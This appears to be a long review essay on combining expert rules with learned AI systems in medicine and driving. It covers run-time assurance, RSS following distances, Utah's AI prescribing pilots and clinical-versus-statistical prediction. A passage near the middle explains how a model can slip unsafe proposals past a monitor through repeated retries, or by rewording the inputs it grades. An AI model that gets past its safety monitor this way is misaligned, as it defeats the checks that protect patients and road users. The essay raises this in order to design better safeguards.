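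For each study, Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan drew 10,000 sets of random weights, keeping only the experts' choice of inputs and the direction in which each one counted. On average, these did about as well as formulas that imitated the experts' own weighting. The experts' sense of how much each input mattered therefore added almost nothing, and nearly all of their contribution came from knowing which inputs mattered and in which direction.

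In a study of Hodgkin's disease, which was then fatal, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients and rated how severe each case was overall. The overall ratings had virtually no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the coded features did predict survival. The doctors had identified the important features but failed to combine them into a useful overall rating.

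Dawes gives a lighter example, a formula that predicts marital happiness by subtracting the rate of arguments from the rate of lovemaking. In one study, only two of 30 happy couples argued more often than they made love, while all 12 unhappy couples did. In a second group of 27, the difference correlated 0.40 with happiness, though neither rate alone predicted it reliably.

Equal weights can also help where no record of outcomes exists. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a bullet that was better at stopping an armed attacker, but opponents said the proposed one caused much worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and the answers gave them three criteria, which were stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on all three. The policymakers could not agree on the weights, so the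 researchers made them equal. They found a bullet that stopped people better than the one in use and was less likely to injure them, and the city adopted it. Dawes admits in a footnote that any weighting would have led to one of only eight bullets, because each of the others was matched or beaten by another bullet on both stopping power and harm. The gain came mostly from having policymakers choose the criteria and ballistics experts rate the bullets.

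The HEART score is almost exactly an improper linear model, because its five items are all scored from 0 to 2. That makes it less surprising that a later statistical check supported its intuitive weights.

His method has limits that matter more in medicine than in admissions. It works when a higher value of an input always changes the prediction in the same direction, or when an expert can recode the input so that it does. Potassium in the blood is dangerous when it is too high or too low, so the useful input is its distance from normal. Sometimes no such recoding is available. Geman and colleagues describe a General Motors foundry where engineers picked 80 variables that might explain why castings failed. None of them predicted much alone, and neither did simple combinations, so adding them up with equal weights would have predicted almost nothing. A flexible algorithm trained on 470 castings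 nevertheless found settings that cut the scrap rate by more than 75%, though it still relied on the engineers' choice of variables.

Dawes also defends correlation as his measure by arguing that most choices involve picking the best of a group. That argument suits a university with a fixed number of places, but not a discharge decision, which depends on the individual patient's risk. Nobody knows what risk a total of 3 represents until someone has counted what happened to patients who scored 3. Adding up points also works badly when one rare fact should decide the case, so such a fact needs its own rule. If Marfan syndrome were a sixth HEART item worth two points, the smoker with a torn aorta would still be one of many patients with moderately high scores.

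### When expert knowledge deserves trust

All this assumes that the experts know which inputs matter. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, and Gary Klein had spent his studying people, such as fire commanders, who judge well under pressure. They expected to disagree about when expert intuition is reliable, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they mostly agreed. They concluded that people develop skilled intuition only if their environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and they have had long practice, with quick and clear feedback, in which to learn those cues.

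Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some could recognise a dangerous infection before a blood test detected it. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases found cues that were not yet in the medical literature, including a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. Long-range political forecasters fail the first condition because the events are too irregular for anyone to learn. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor in the early 1900s whose predictions of typhoid came true because he infected the patients himself, by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands.

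The same person can be skilled at one task and not at another. Auditors may be good with unpaid invoices and poor at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters do better with temperature than with hail. An expert's confidence doesn't reveal which tasks they are skilled at. An emergency doctor who suspects a blocked artery from a heart tracing often learns within hours whether the artery was blocked, but may never hear what happened to a patient they sent home. On Kahneman and Klein's conditions, the doctor's reading of the tracing deserves more trust than their feeling that a patient is safe to leave.

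People who want to use expertise tend to read these conditions generously. Goldfarb and colleagues, for example, suggest that intelligence analysis arguably meets them. But Kahneman and Klein cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau that lists intelligence analysts among the professions whose experienced members performed poorly. Some tasks within intelligence work may still qualify, but identifying them would require evidence.

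The two conditions concern intuition, but much expert structure rests on theory. Dawes, Faust and Meehl generally favoured statistics over judgement, but they wrote in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that a prediction from theory can do better when the forecaster knows the causes at work and can measure them well. Astronomers predict eclipses this way. Predicting the danger of Marfan syndrome comes fairly close to this standard, since doctors know that the syndrome weakens the wall of the aorta and can measure the aorta's width. Parole predictions fall far short of it. Dawes and colleagues mention in their 1993 chapter that a prisoner's future may depend on which old friends he happens to meet in his first days out, and no theory predicts whom he will meet.

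A rule can also earn trust through direct tests, wherever it came from. Nobody has to trust the intuition behind HEART's weights any more, because trials and cohort studies have measured the outcomes. But testing can't keep a rule current. Kahneman and Klein's requirements for replacing judgement with an algorithm include a low likelihood that changing conditions will make it obsolete, and new troponin tests have already weakened HEART's claim to meet that requirement. Experts' rules are also sometimes simply wrong.

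### The 2026 argument for specialised systems

Some researchers go further and say that medicine should avoid general models altogether. Wasi (2026), in *Position*, argues that language systems for biomedicine should consist of small modules, each doing one clinical task with its own data, tests and explanations. Engineers could replace one module without retraining the rest. Wasi also presents a formal proof that general models are unsuited to medicine.

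The proof fails because its first step compares a general model that performs T tasks with a specialist that performs one. It multiplies the general model's error rate by T and by the severity of an error, but a hospital that gives up the general model needs T specialists, and their errors add up too. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the general model errs on 4% of cases in each while the specialists err on 5%. Wasi's ratio makes the general model eight times as risky, although it makes fewer mistakes on every task. The severity of medical errors doesn't help the argument either. Wasi lets it grow towards infinity, but it appears in both risks and cancels out of the ratio. When both sides do the same work, the result depends only on whether specialists are more accurate, which the proof assumes.

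The second step adds up the variance of the data for all the tasks, plus a term for how each pair of tasks varies together. Wasi says these terms are often negative in medicine and amplify the noise, but negative terms make a sum smaller. Two tasks with a variance of 1 each and a covariance of −0.5 have a total of 1, the same as one task alone. The law schools are a practical counterexample to the wider claim that mixing sources hurts, because each school's predictions improved when it borrowed from the others.

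In the third step, Wasi assumes that a model becomes harder to interpret in proportion to its size and its number of tasks, but measures neither effect. Wasi then combines accuracy, interpretability and risk into a single score and shows that the general model's score falls to zero as errors become more harmful. The specialist's score also falls to zero unless its error rate shrinks at least as fast as the harm grows.

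Wasi's examples are better than the proof, but several are old. One small medical model beat GPT-3.5 by 12% on licensing exams, and another system beat GPT-4 at sorting sepsis patients. OpenAI has since replaced both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 several times. Wasi cites BiomedGPT early in the paper as an example of the trend towards general medical AI and later as evidence for specialist models. The strongest example is CNS-CLIP, which was trained only on neurosurgical figures and their captions. It put the right match among its top five 48.8% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the general version. Eric Oermann, the senior author of the NYU study in which general models beat clinical tools, also helped build CNS-CLIP. The two results are compatible, because specialised training can help with unusual images while a general model answers doctors' questions better.

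Other research does not find a general advantage for specialist models. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) notes that there was still no conclusive evidence that medical models consistently beat general ones in everyday practice. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that specialist models had trouble with rare kinds of medical image and that general ones were a workable alternative, whereas Wasi expects general models to do worst where data are rarest. General models also perform unevenly. In *CP-Env* (2025), a simulated hospital, the fairly small Qwen3-30B led in general surgery, while GPT-5 was the most consistent across departments. The paper credits small models with targeted knowledge, but Qwen3-30B is a general model, so its lead is weak evidence for specialisation.

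The advantage of the modular design is that a hospital can test a sepsis module on sepsis patients, find out how often it fails and replace it without changing anything else. But a router has to choose the module for each patient. *PRISM-Consult* (2025) proposes a panel of small specialist models that a hospital can audit, and its case depends on sending patients reliably to the right one. If the router is right 95% of the time, the right specialist is correct 95% of the time and the wrong specialist is never correct, the whole system is correct about 90% of the time. A general model that was correct 92% of the time would do better. The man with chest pain and Marfan syndrome is the kind of patient who might be sent to a heart-attack module that wasn't built to recognize a torn aorta.

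*Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026) proposes that a general model coordinate specialist models and clinicians. That may well be sensible, but it leaves open what happens when they disagree, and a specialist does not constrain the general model if that model can ignore it.

### Knowing a rule and having to follow it

Defenders of general models reply that these models were trained on the cardiology textbooks, the HEART papers and the drug labels, so they already contain the experts' knowledge and building it in again adds nothing.

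Reading gives the model the expert's figure, but the hospital still doesn't know how much weight the model will put on it. In the formula above, somebody chooses w after considering how good the expert is and how far the patients have changed. In a general model, training sets something like w for every piece of knowledge, but nobody can look it up, and it may change with the wording of the note. The texts also disagree. They include the original HEART score, simplified versions for general practice, and troponin limits for tests that laboratories have since replaced, and a hospital needs the model to use the same one every time. Looking up the literature first does not guarantee that, as OpenEvidence's dosing error showed.

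Goldfarb and colleagues offer some evidence from current models. They had experts write explicit standards for judging the sources that AI systems cite in answers about the news, then built an automated grader around those standards. The grader agreed with the experts far better than a leading general model without the standards did, and repeatedly rewriting the general model's instructions did not close the gap. The general model had presumably been trained on plenty of writing about good journalism. But the experts had used the same standards to produce the right answers, so the general model was scored against standards it had not been given. Goldfarb and colleagues also work for Forum AI, which builds such graders. The result is good evidence that a model will not apply a particular set of standards unless someone supplies it, and weaker evidence that those standards are the best ones.

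The reply still has some force. A model trained on the HEART papers may also have been trained on the later work on troponin, and could discount an outdated item years before a committee revises the rule. Forcing it to follow the rule would waste that knowledge. The formula also counts against absolute obedience, because w reaches 1 only if the expert is never wrong or the data are worthless. The statistical argument therefore supports giving expert knowledge substantial weight, and sometimes most of the weight, when the goal is the best estimate on average. A rule that the model may never break needs a different justification, based on how much harm the worst errors do.

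## The case for a learned system inside fixed limits

People who hold the third view let the model choose and use expert knowledge to fix what it may not do. They justify a limit by the decisions it changes. A program that stops a general model from discharging any chest-pain patient with a HEART score of 4 or more matters only when the model would otherwise send such a patient home. If the department accepts risks of up to 2%, the limit does more good than harm as long as more than 2% of the patients it keeps from being discharged would have had an event. Among all middle scorers in the Dutch trial, 20.3% did. A good model would pick out the safer patients to discharge, so the rate among them would be lower, and a very good model might get it below 2%. Until someone shows that a model does this, the department is better off keeping the limit, even if the model judges most patients better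 than the score does.

Engineers have used the same arrangement for decades in aircraft and other machines. They call it *run-time assurance*.

### How run-time assurance works

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a design with four parts:

1. The *primary controller* proposes each action. It can be a neural network or a human pilot, and nobody has to prove that it is safe.
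2. The *monitor* predicts what would happen if the machine carried out the proposal.
3. The *fallback* is a simple action that engineers have verified in advance, such as braking hard.
4. The *switching rule* sends either the proposal or the fallback to the controls.

The monitor has to check whether the fallback would still work after the proposed action, because a crash can become unavoidable before it happens. For example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the crash.

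Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall 30 metres away, and its brakes can slow it by 8 m/s², so it needs 25 metres to stop. Its network keeps proposing to continue at the same speed for another tenth of a second. The first step would leave the car 28 metres from the wall, where it could still stop, so the switching rule allows it. The second would leave 26 metres, so the rule allows that too. The third would leave only 24 metres, so the rule rejects it and brakes, and the car stops a metre short of the wall.

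Each step the rule permits leaves the fallback usable. At the next step, either the new proposal passes or the car uses the fallback the monitor has just checked. The guarantee holds whatever the network proposes, provided the monitor has the car's correct position and speed and the brakes work as expected. Developers can therefore replace the network without repeating the proof, which is useful when models change faster than anyone can finish a trial of them.

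*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the fallback only has to be simple, verified and able to keep the system safe or make it safe again. It doesn't have to drive well. Designers also have to decide when the primary controller gets control back. If that happens at once, the machine may switch rapidly between the two controllers, so some systems keep the fallback in control until they meet a separate release condition. Others avoid switching and change the primary controller's proposed action only as much as safety requires.

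Hobbs and colleagues take their main example from the F-16 fighter, in which the pilot is the primary controller. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The automatic ground collision avoidance system, which the Air Force had installed less than two years earlier, then rolled the wings level and pulled up.

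Medicine seldom has such a dependable fallback. A fighter jet can climb and a car can usually brake, though a car's fallback can itself do harm. The NOHARM study of medical advice found that doing nothing can be dangerous too. A medical system therefore usually falls back on passing the case to a doctor, which works only if one is available in time.

### A safe following distance

The best-known limit of this kind for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at Mobileye, a company that sells driving technology, and presented in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS is a mathematical version of five common-sense rules. Under these rules, a driver must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on right of way, must take care where the view is limited, and must avoid any accident they can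 avoid without causing another.

The first rule becomes a minimum gap between two cars travelling in the same direction. In the worst case that RSS allows for, the front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car speeds up until it responds, then brakes more gently than the front car. The smallest safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The symbols mean:

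- d is the gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car.
- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most that the rear car may accelerate during that time.
- b_r is the least that the rear car brakes afterwards.
- b_f is the most that the front car brakes.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is half a second and the rear car may accelerate at 3 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 metres before it responds and reaches 21.5 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car, braking at 8 m/s², stops in 25 metres. The gap must therefore be 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

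The table shows how much the answer depends on the braking values. Its last column gives the number of cars that could pass along one lane in an hour if each were five metres long and kept exactly the minimum gap.

| Rear car brakes at least | Front car brakes at most | Minimum gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 14 m | 3,700 |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 43 m | 1,500 |
| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 48 m | 1,350 |
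| 4 m/s² | No limit (stops instantly) | 68 m | 980 |

Every row uses the same formula, so safety depends on the assumed values. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², a rear car that follows 43 metres behind and does only what RSS requires will hit it at about 23 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails if the front car brakes harder than they assumed. They also warn that a very cautious value would stop traffic from flowing normally, and they want regulators to choose the numbers. Regulators would then be deciding how much risk to accept in return for how much traffic, which the proof can't determine.

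### What a proof covers

Engineers can check a limit like this by *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a design or program meets a stated requirement. In *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), researchers modeled the RSS rule for following another car in a theorem prover and proved that it prevents collisions. They then converted the model into working code in a way that preserved the proof.

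Such checking is worthwhile even for a short formula. *Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) corrects a small error in the original derivation of the RSS gap. An engineer at a car-parts company had noticed the error and posted about it on LinkedIn.

Proofs used to be too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI models can now write much of a machine-checked proof, which makes verification cheaper. If that also works for monitors and fallbacks, more industries will be able to afford verified limits. But cheaper proofs will not help anyone choose the right requirement, because a theorem prover would accept either the 14-metre gap or the 43-metre one, given the assumptions behind each.

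Verifying the learned system itself is much harder. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an expert committee, says methods for verifying neural networks are orders of magnitude short of handling the networks that cars use to see. It also concludes that scaling these methods up to give meaningful guarantees for large general models is infeasible. Engineers who want a proof therefore have good reason to verify a small program around the model instead.

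### The case that Mobileye and GM make

Mobileye's strongest argument is that road testing alone is an impractical way to show that a self-driving car is safe enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start from a rate of one fatal accident per million hours of human driving and argue that the public will expect machines to be a thousand times safer, which means one per billion hours. Demonstrating that rate by driving would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles. Even a spotless record of that length would be weak evidence, because a system that averages one fatal accident per billion hours has a 37% chance of completing a billion hours without any. The company would also have to start again whenever it changed the planning software. With a proven limit on what the car may do, the company can change the learned part without redoing the proof.

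In *Autonomous decisions*, Mobileye's founders, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), imagine a car that fails once in a million hours because of 1,000 rare situations, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in any hour. To reach the company's target of one failure in 10 million hours, developers must fix 900 of these situations. A million cars driving an hour a day would meet one of them daily, so the founders estimate that fixing 900 would take about three years.

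Their estimate is too low, because each fix leaves fewer situations to discover and the remaining ones turn up less often. On their own assumptions, the process would take more than six years. But they also assume that each fix solves only one situation. A general model trained on one overturned lorry may well learn to handle others, which would shorten the process, though nobody can know in advance by how much.

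Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also point out that people who train end-to-end systems still write rules. Human drivers often roll through stop signs, so Tesla had to remove examples of this from its training data. This rule about training data is harder for an outsider to inspect than a limit in the car's software, and it doesn't guarantee that the car will stop. They would use an exact calculation instead of learning where one exists, just as ChatGPT runs a short program to multiply two large numbers.

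Mobileye sells systems built this way, and its marketing goes further than the research. In *Implementing the RSS Model*, the company states that a car using RSS "will never cause an accident" and predicts cars a thousand times better than human drivers. The first claim depends on RSS's own definition of causing an accident. A car boxed in by traffic on a motorway can follow every RSS rule and still be hit. The guarantee also covers only the car's decisions, so it does not apply if the car fails to detect a pedestrian.

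General Motors makes a similar case for its own design. *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a system that learns to drive from end to end but also produces a readable map of the objects around it, with limits on the paths it may take. Agarwal, who directs GM's onboard autonomy work, says that such limits make an end-to-end model safer, but that the model remains hard to understand and test and still needs a great deal of data. He therefore wants structure inside the model as well, which moves GM some way towards the second view. He offers no test results, and the makers' arguments for the two designs do not show how either performs on the road.

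### An independent view

The National Academies committee, which had no driving system to sell, reached a similar conclusion about design. Its report contrasts the 97.0% accuracy of a leading image classifier with the failure rate of one in a billion that engineers commonly require of safety-critical systems. The comparison is loose, because the first figure is per photograph and the second is usually per hour, and a car sees a pedestrian in many successive images. But the gap is wide enough to support the committee's conclusion that existing learning methods cannot close it by themselves. Engineers must therefore design systems that are safer than their learned parts, for instance by adding radar for when the cameras fail.

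The committee is less confident than the companies that such additions will be enough. A car meant only for motorways in good weather needs a detector that can tell when the car has left those conditions. The committee warns that if this detector relies on a learned vision system, it will make mistakes too. Developers also test detectors for unfamiliar objects on examples they have already collected, and nobody can check before the system is in use whether the unfamiliar objects it later meets will resemble those examples. The report describes the state of knowledge at the end of 2024. Vision models have improved since, but better accuracy alone does not make it possible to check that resemblance in advance.

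### Why a monitor adds less than it seems to

Suppose a driving model makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 hours and its monitor misses 1% of those errors. If the two fail independently, a dangerous error gets through once in

100,000 × 100 = 10,000,000 hours

which happens to be Mobileye's target. Now suppose that a tenth of the model's errors come from something that also blinds the monitor, such as low sun shining into a camera that both of them use. The monitor misses all of those and 1% of the rest, so the share it misses is

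0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

A dangerous error now gets through about once in 900,000 hours, roughly eleven times as often as first calculated. Improving the monitor barely helps, because even if it caught every error it could detect, a dangerous error would still get through once in a million hours. If shared causes account for just 1% of the model's errors, the failure rate is still double the first estimate.

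GM's design is exposed to this problem. Agarwal describes one shared network that processes the sensor data for both the part that plans the car's path and the readable map, which the limits can also use. If that network misses a cyclist, the planner may drive towards the cyclist and the limits may not stop it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose a better arrangement, with at least two independent sensing systems for every object, but it works only to the extent that the systems are independent. Fog, for example, can impair a camera and a laser scanner together. In nuclear power, according to *GURU* (2026), the main worry of this kind is a software fault that every identical copy shares, and the usual defence is to build the copies differently.

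Language models can also get unsafe proposals past a monitor by retrying. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) considers a monitor that accepts 5% of unsafe proposals. If a model submits ten unsafe proposals and the monitor's mistakes are independent, the chance that the monitor accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. After 50 attempts it is 92%. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because developers routinely have models retry after a rejection.

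Wan and colleagues address this by having the monitor work out the full set of safe actions before it considers any proposal, using only information that the model did not supply. Retries could get past the HEART limit if the model that proposes discharge also grades how suspicious the patient's history sounds. The program only adds up the points, so the model could bring a total of 4 down to 3 by describing the pain differently. A doctor or a different model should therefore grade the history.

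Wan and colleagues also prove that a monitor cannot be both reliable and useful when two situations give it the same inputs but need different decisions. Suppose two smokers both score 3, but one has Marfan syndrome and a torn aorta. A program that uses only the five HEART items must treat them alike, so if it lets the healthy man go home 95% of the time, it will let the other go home just as often. Verifying the program cannot fix this. Either the program needs more information, or the model, whose input includes the Marfan syndrome, has to keep the man in hospital without the program's help.

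### Limits on an AI that prescribes

Outside engineering, regulators can set limits without a monitor that predicts the future. On 5 October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews each decision afterwards, and from then on a doctor checks a weekly sample. The pilot lasts one year, according to Sunil (2026) in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*.

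The short list limits how bad a mistake can be, whatever the AI concludes about the patient, while the staged review measures how often the AI makes mistakes. The review can detect only fairly common ones. If the AI made a serious error with one patient in 200, there would be a 61% chance of finding none among the first 100 patients and an 8% chance of finding none among the first 500. Both stages would probably miss an error that affected one patient in 10,000. That may be acceptable for acne creams, because the list has already ruled out the most dangerous drugs, but 500 patients would be far too few to justify letting an AI prescribe blood thinners.

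For the first 100 patients, the doctor's approval is a hard limit, because no prescription reaches the patient without it. Later reviews can only discover a mistake after the patient has the prescription. A list of permitted drugs doesn't prevent misdiagnosis, since the AI could prescribe an acne drug on the list to a patient who has a different disease that needs other care.

Utah had already allowed an AI from another company, Doctronic, to renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes these renewals as routine and based on guidelines. But in April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern, according to Utah DOPL and OAIP's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The new acne pilot is one of three the state added in October, according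 to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The other two cover prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy.

### Hazards that nobody listed

Critics object that a limit covers only the hazards someone thought of. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the example of existing driving monitors, which mostly check for collisions and whether the car stays on drivable ground. A vehicle can pass those checks at every moment and still make a choice that leaves it unable to finish its task.

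In medicine the objection is stronger, because most of the severe errors in the NOHARM study were omissions. A maximum dose stops a model from recommending too much of a drug, but not from omitting the drug. Designers can partly solve this by requiring certain steps before an action is allowed. For example, a program could refuse any discharge for chest pain until the record contains a troponin result. But somebody still has to know in advance which omission to look for.

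Supporters of limits can reply that they never meant the limits to cover everything. The model remains free to respond to dangers that no rule mentions, such as Marfan syndrome. This is a good answer to anyone who would rely on rules alone. But then protection against unlisted hazards depends entirely on the model, so proving a limit is no reason to test the model less. Hobbs and colleagues likewise write that run-time assurance cannot replace some level of confidence in the primary controller.

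### The harm that limits do

Limits also cause harm when they trigger needlessly. The driving model from the earlier example makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 hours. If its monitor brakes needlessly once in 100 hours, and one needless stop in a thousand leads to a crash, the monitor causes a crash every 100,000 hours, which cancels out everything it prevents. The better the model becomes, the fewer needless stops the monitor can make before it causes more crashes than it prevents.

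The designers of the F-16 system ranked preventing collisions third among their aims, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. To find out what counted as interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained to act. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

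The right balance depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Hobbs and colleagues contrast the fighter with a lift, whose doors can reopen needlessly many times because passengers can always take the stairs. A chest-pain limit falls in between, because a needless admission takes up a bed but does much less harm than a missed heart attack.

Hobbs and colleagues also advise against adding run-time assurance where a simple controller would be enough, since every extra component costs money and can fail. If HEART alone were good enough for every discharge decision, a hospital would not need a general model limited by HEART.

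F-16 pilots accepted their system partly because they could interrupt it or turn it off. A hospital could similarly let its doctors, but not the model, override a limit. The limit's value would then depend on whether doctors are right more often than the limit is when they overrule it.

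## Does an expert or a formula combine evidence better?

How often doctors would be right to overrule a limit depends partly on how well they combine evidence in ordinary cases. Researchers have compared experts with formulas at this task since the 1920s, and the formulas have usually done as well or better. This record, which people often cite as a reason to trust algorithms, does not show that a system should do without expert knowledge, because experts supplied much of what went into the winning formulas.

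### Meehl's question

Paul Meehl came to psychology through Freud, then trained at the University of Minnesota under behaviourists who trusted only measurement. His book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) grew out of the conflict between these influences. In it, he asks whether a clinician or a statistical rule predicts more accurately from the same facts about a person when there are only a few possible outcomes, such as a prisoner breaking parole or not. Recht points out that Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

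Meehl distinguished collecting facts from combining them, and the comparison between expert and formula concerns only the combining. A formula may still depend on skilled people for its inputs. For example, a psychologist's impression that a patient seems hostile can go into the formula as a rating from 1 to 5. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004) describes a typical design, in which researchers ask heart specialists which features of an electrocardiogram they look at, fit a statistical model to those features, and compare its predictions with the specialists' own.

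Comparisons between experts and formulas can easily be unfair. Testing a formula on the cases used to build it makes it look more accurate than it is, and so does letting clinicians skip the hardest cases. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, excluded studies in which the clinicians and the formula made predictions about different people. They found that most studies gave the clinician more information than the formula, and none gave the formula more.

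In 1954 Meehl had 16 to 20 studies comparing formulas with clinicians, depending on how strictly he chose them. The formula did about as well as the clinicians or better in all but one, and Grove and Meehl later reclassified that one as a tie because its statistics were inflated. Meehl was cautious about generalizing because, according to the passages in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, nearly all the studies involved predicting success in training, a return to crime or recovery from psychosis. He also warned that readers knew little about the clinicians' skill, and that a physician described only as Bavarian might not be representative.

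### Burgess's parole score

In the earliest of these studies, from 1928, the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess examined the records of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons. He listed 21 facts about each man, such as his crime, his age and his previous offences, and counted how many favoured success on parole, giving each fact the same weight.

*Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* (Burgess, 1936) describes a table, based on 1,000 cases, that the prison at Joliet used. The table divided the men into nine groups, whose parole violation rates ran from 1.5% to 76%. The groups at the extremes were small. Recht's figures, which produce the same two rates, are one violation among 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors and 19 among 25 men with fewer than five.

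Prison psychiatrists had also made predictions about the men. By Meehl's account, two psychiatrists were right 85% and 80% of the time when they predicted success, compared with 76% for Burgess's count. When they predicted failure, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 69% for the count. Recht reports that the count was right 86% of the time when it predicted success and 51% when it predicted failure, with ten favourable factors as the dividing line. His figures may differ from Meehl's because of a stricter standard for predicting success, which would make those predictions more reliable but put more men who would succeed among the predicted failures. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, while the count covered every man.

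Burgess did not test his count on new prisoners, so its reported accuracy is somewhat inflated. Grove and Meehl consider the effect negligible because Burgess had so many cases and did not fit any weights. He found that the statistics on each factor nearly always agreed with common sense, which held, for instance, that men with steady work records were better risks. The formula's advantage came from applying common sense consistently across 3,000 cases.

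### Extra information did not rescue the experts

The table shows three other well-known comparisons. The figures for students are correlations with their actual grades, and the others are percentages of correct predictions.

| Researcher | What people tried to predict | Experts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbin (1943) | First-term grades of 73 male students | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Sarbin (1943) | First-term grades of 89 female students | 0.69 | 0.70 |
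| Wittman (1941) | How well 343 patients with schizophrenia did after electroshock therapy | 45% | 81% |
| Goldberg (1965) | Whether 861 patients had a neurosis or a psychosis | 62% | 70% |

In Sarbin's study, a clerk put two numbers, a student's high school rank and an aptitude test score, into an equation based on earlier students. The counsellors had both numbers as well as interest and personality tests, an eight-page form and an interview, but the extra material gave them no advantage. In a closer comparison at Harvard from 1936, one of three members of the dean's office predicted the grades of 100 freshmen slightly better than the formula did, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

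Wittman's scale had 30 items, many of them impressionistic, including a Freudian judgement of the patient's character. She also set the weights by judgement, based on how much importance earlier studies had given each item. The psychiatrists probably had an unfair advantage, because the staff who made the predictions seem to have helped judge the outcomes. The psychiatrists still did far worse than the scale, which was made up of observations they were used to making.

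The 861 patients in Dawes's comparison of weights came from a study by Lewis Goldberg. In it, 29 judges, from trainees to experienced psychologists, worked from each patient's scores on a personality test. The most accurate rule added three of the scores and subtracted two others. It was right 70% of the time, while the judges averaged 62% and the best of them reached 67%. Even comparing the rule with the best judge favors the experts, because nobody knew beforehand who that would be. Meehl had warned that the top performer in such a group may just be the luckiest of several similarly skilled guessers.

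Hillel Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, which Dawes describes, shows more directly that experts go wrong when they combine evidence. A formula could predict survival from three pathologists' ratings of nine biopsy features, but the pathologists' overall ratings could not. Meehl had described a similar result among skilled readers of interview records. A crude index of their ratings on specific points correlated 0.52 with how 47 new clients later progressed, while the readers' overall predictions were no better than chance and did not agree with one another.

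Both groups of experts had trouble holding many observations in mind and giving each the same importance from one case to the next.

### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

Einhorn fitted his formula to how long the patients had lived. Other researchers have fitted formulas to an expert's own predictions, without any outcome data. They give the expert a set of cases, record the predictions and find the weights that reproduce them most closely. The resulting formula, called a *model of the judge*, often predicts the real outcomes better than the expert does.

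The explanation is that people are inconsistent. A tired admissions officer may rate an application a 5 that would have got a 7 that morning. The model keeps the officer's usual weights and drops the fluctuation. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, use an equation that separates the two:

r = G × R_s × R_e + C × √(1 − R_s²) × √(1 − R_e²)

The symbols are all correlations:

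- r is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judge's predictions and the outcomes.
- R_e is how well the best linear formula could predict the outcomes from the available facts.
- R_s is the judge's consistency, or how closely a linear formula can reproduce the judge's predictions.
- G is how well the formula for the judge agrees with the formula for the outcomes.
- C is how far the part of the judge's predictions that the formula misses matches the part of the outcomes that the formula misses.

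The model of the judge has an accuracy of G × R_e. If C is zero, the judge's own accuracy is G × R_e × R_s, which is lower because R_s is less than 1 for any real person. For example, if G is 0.9, R_e is 0.6 and R_s is 0.8, the model's accuracy is 0.54 and the judge's is 0.43.

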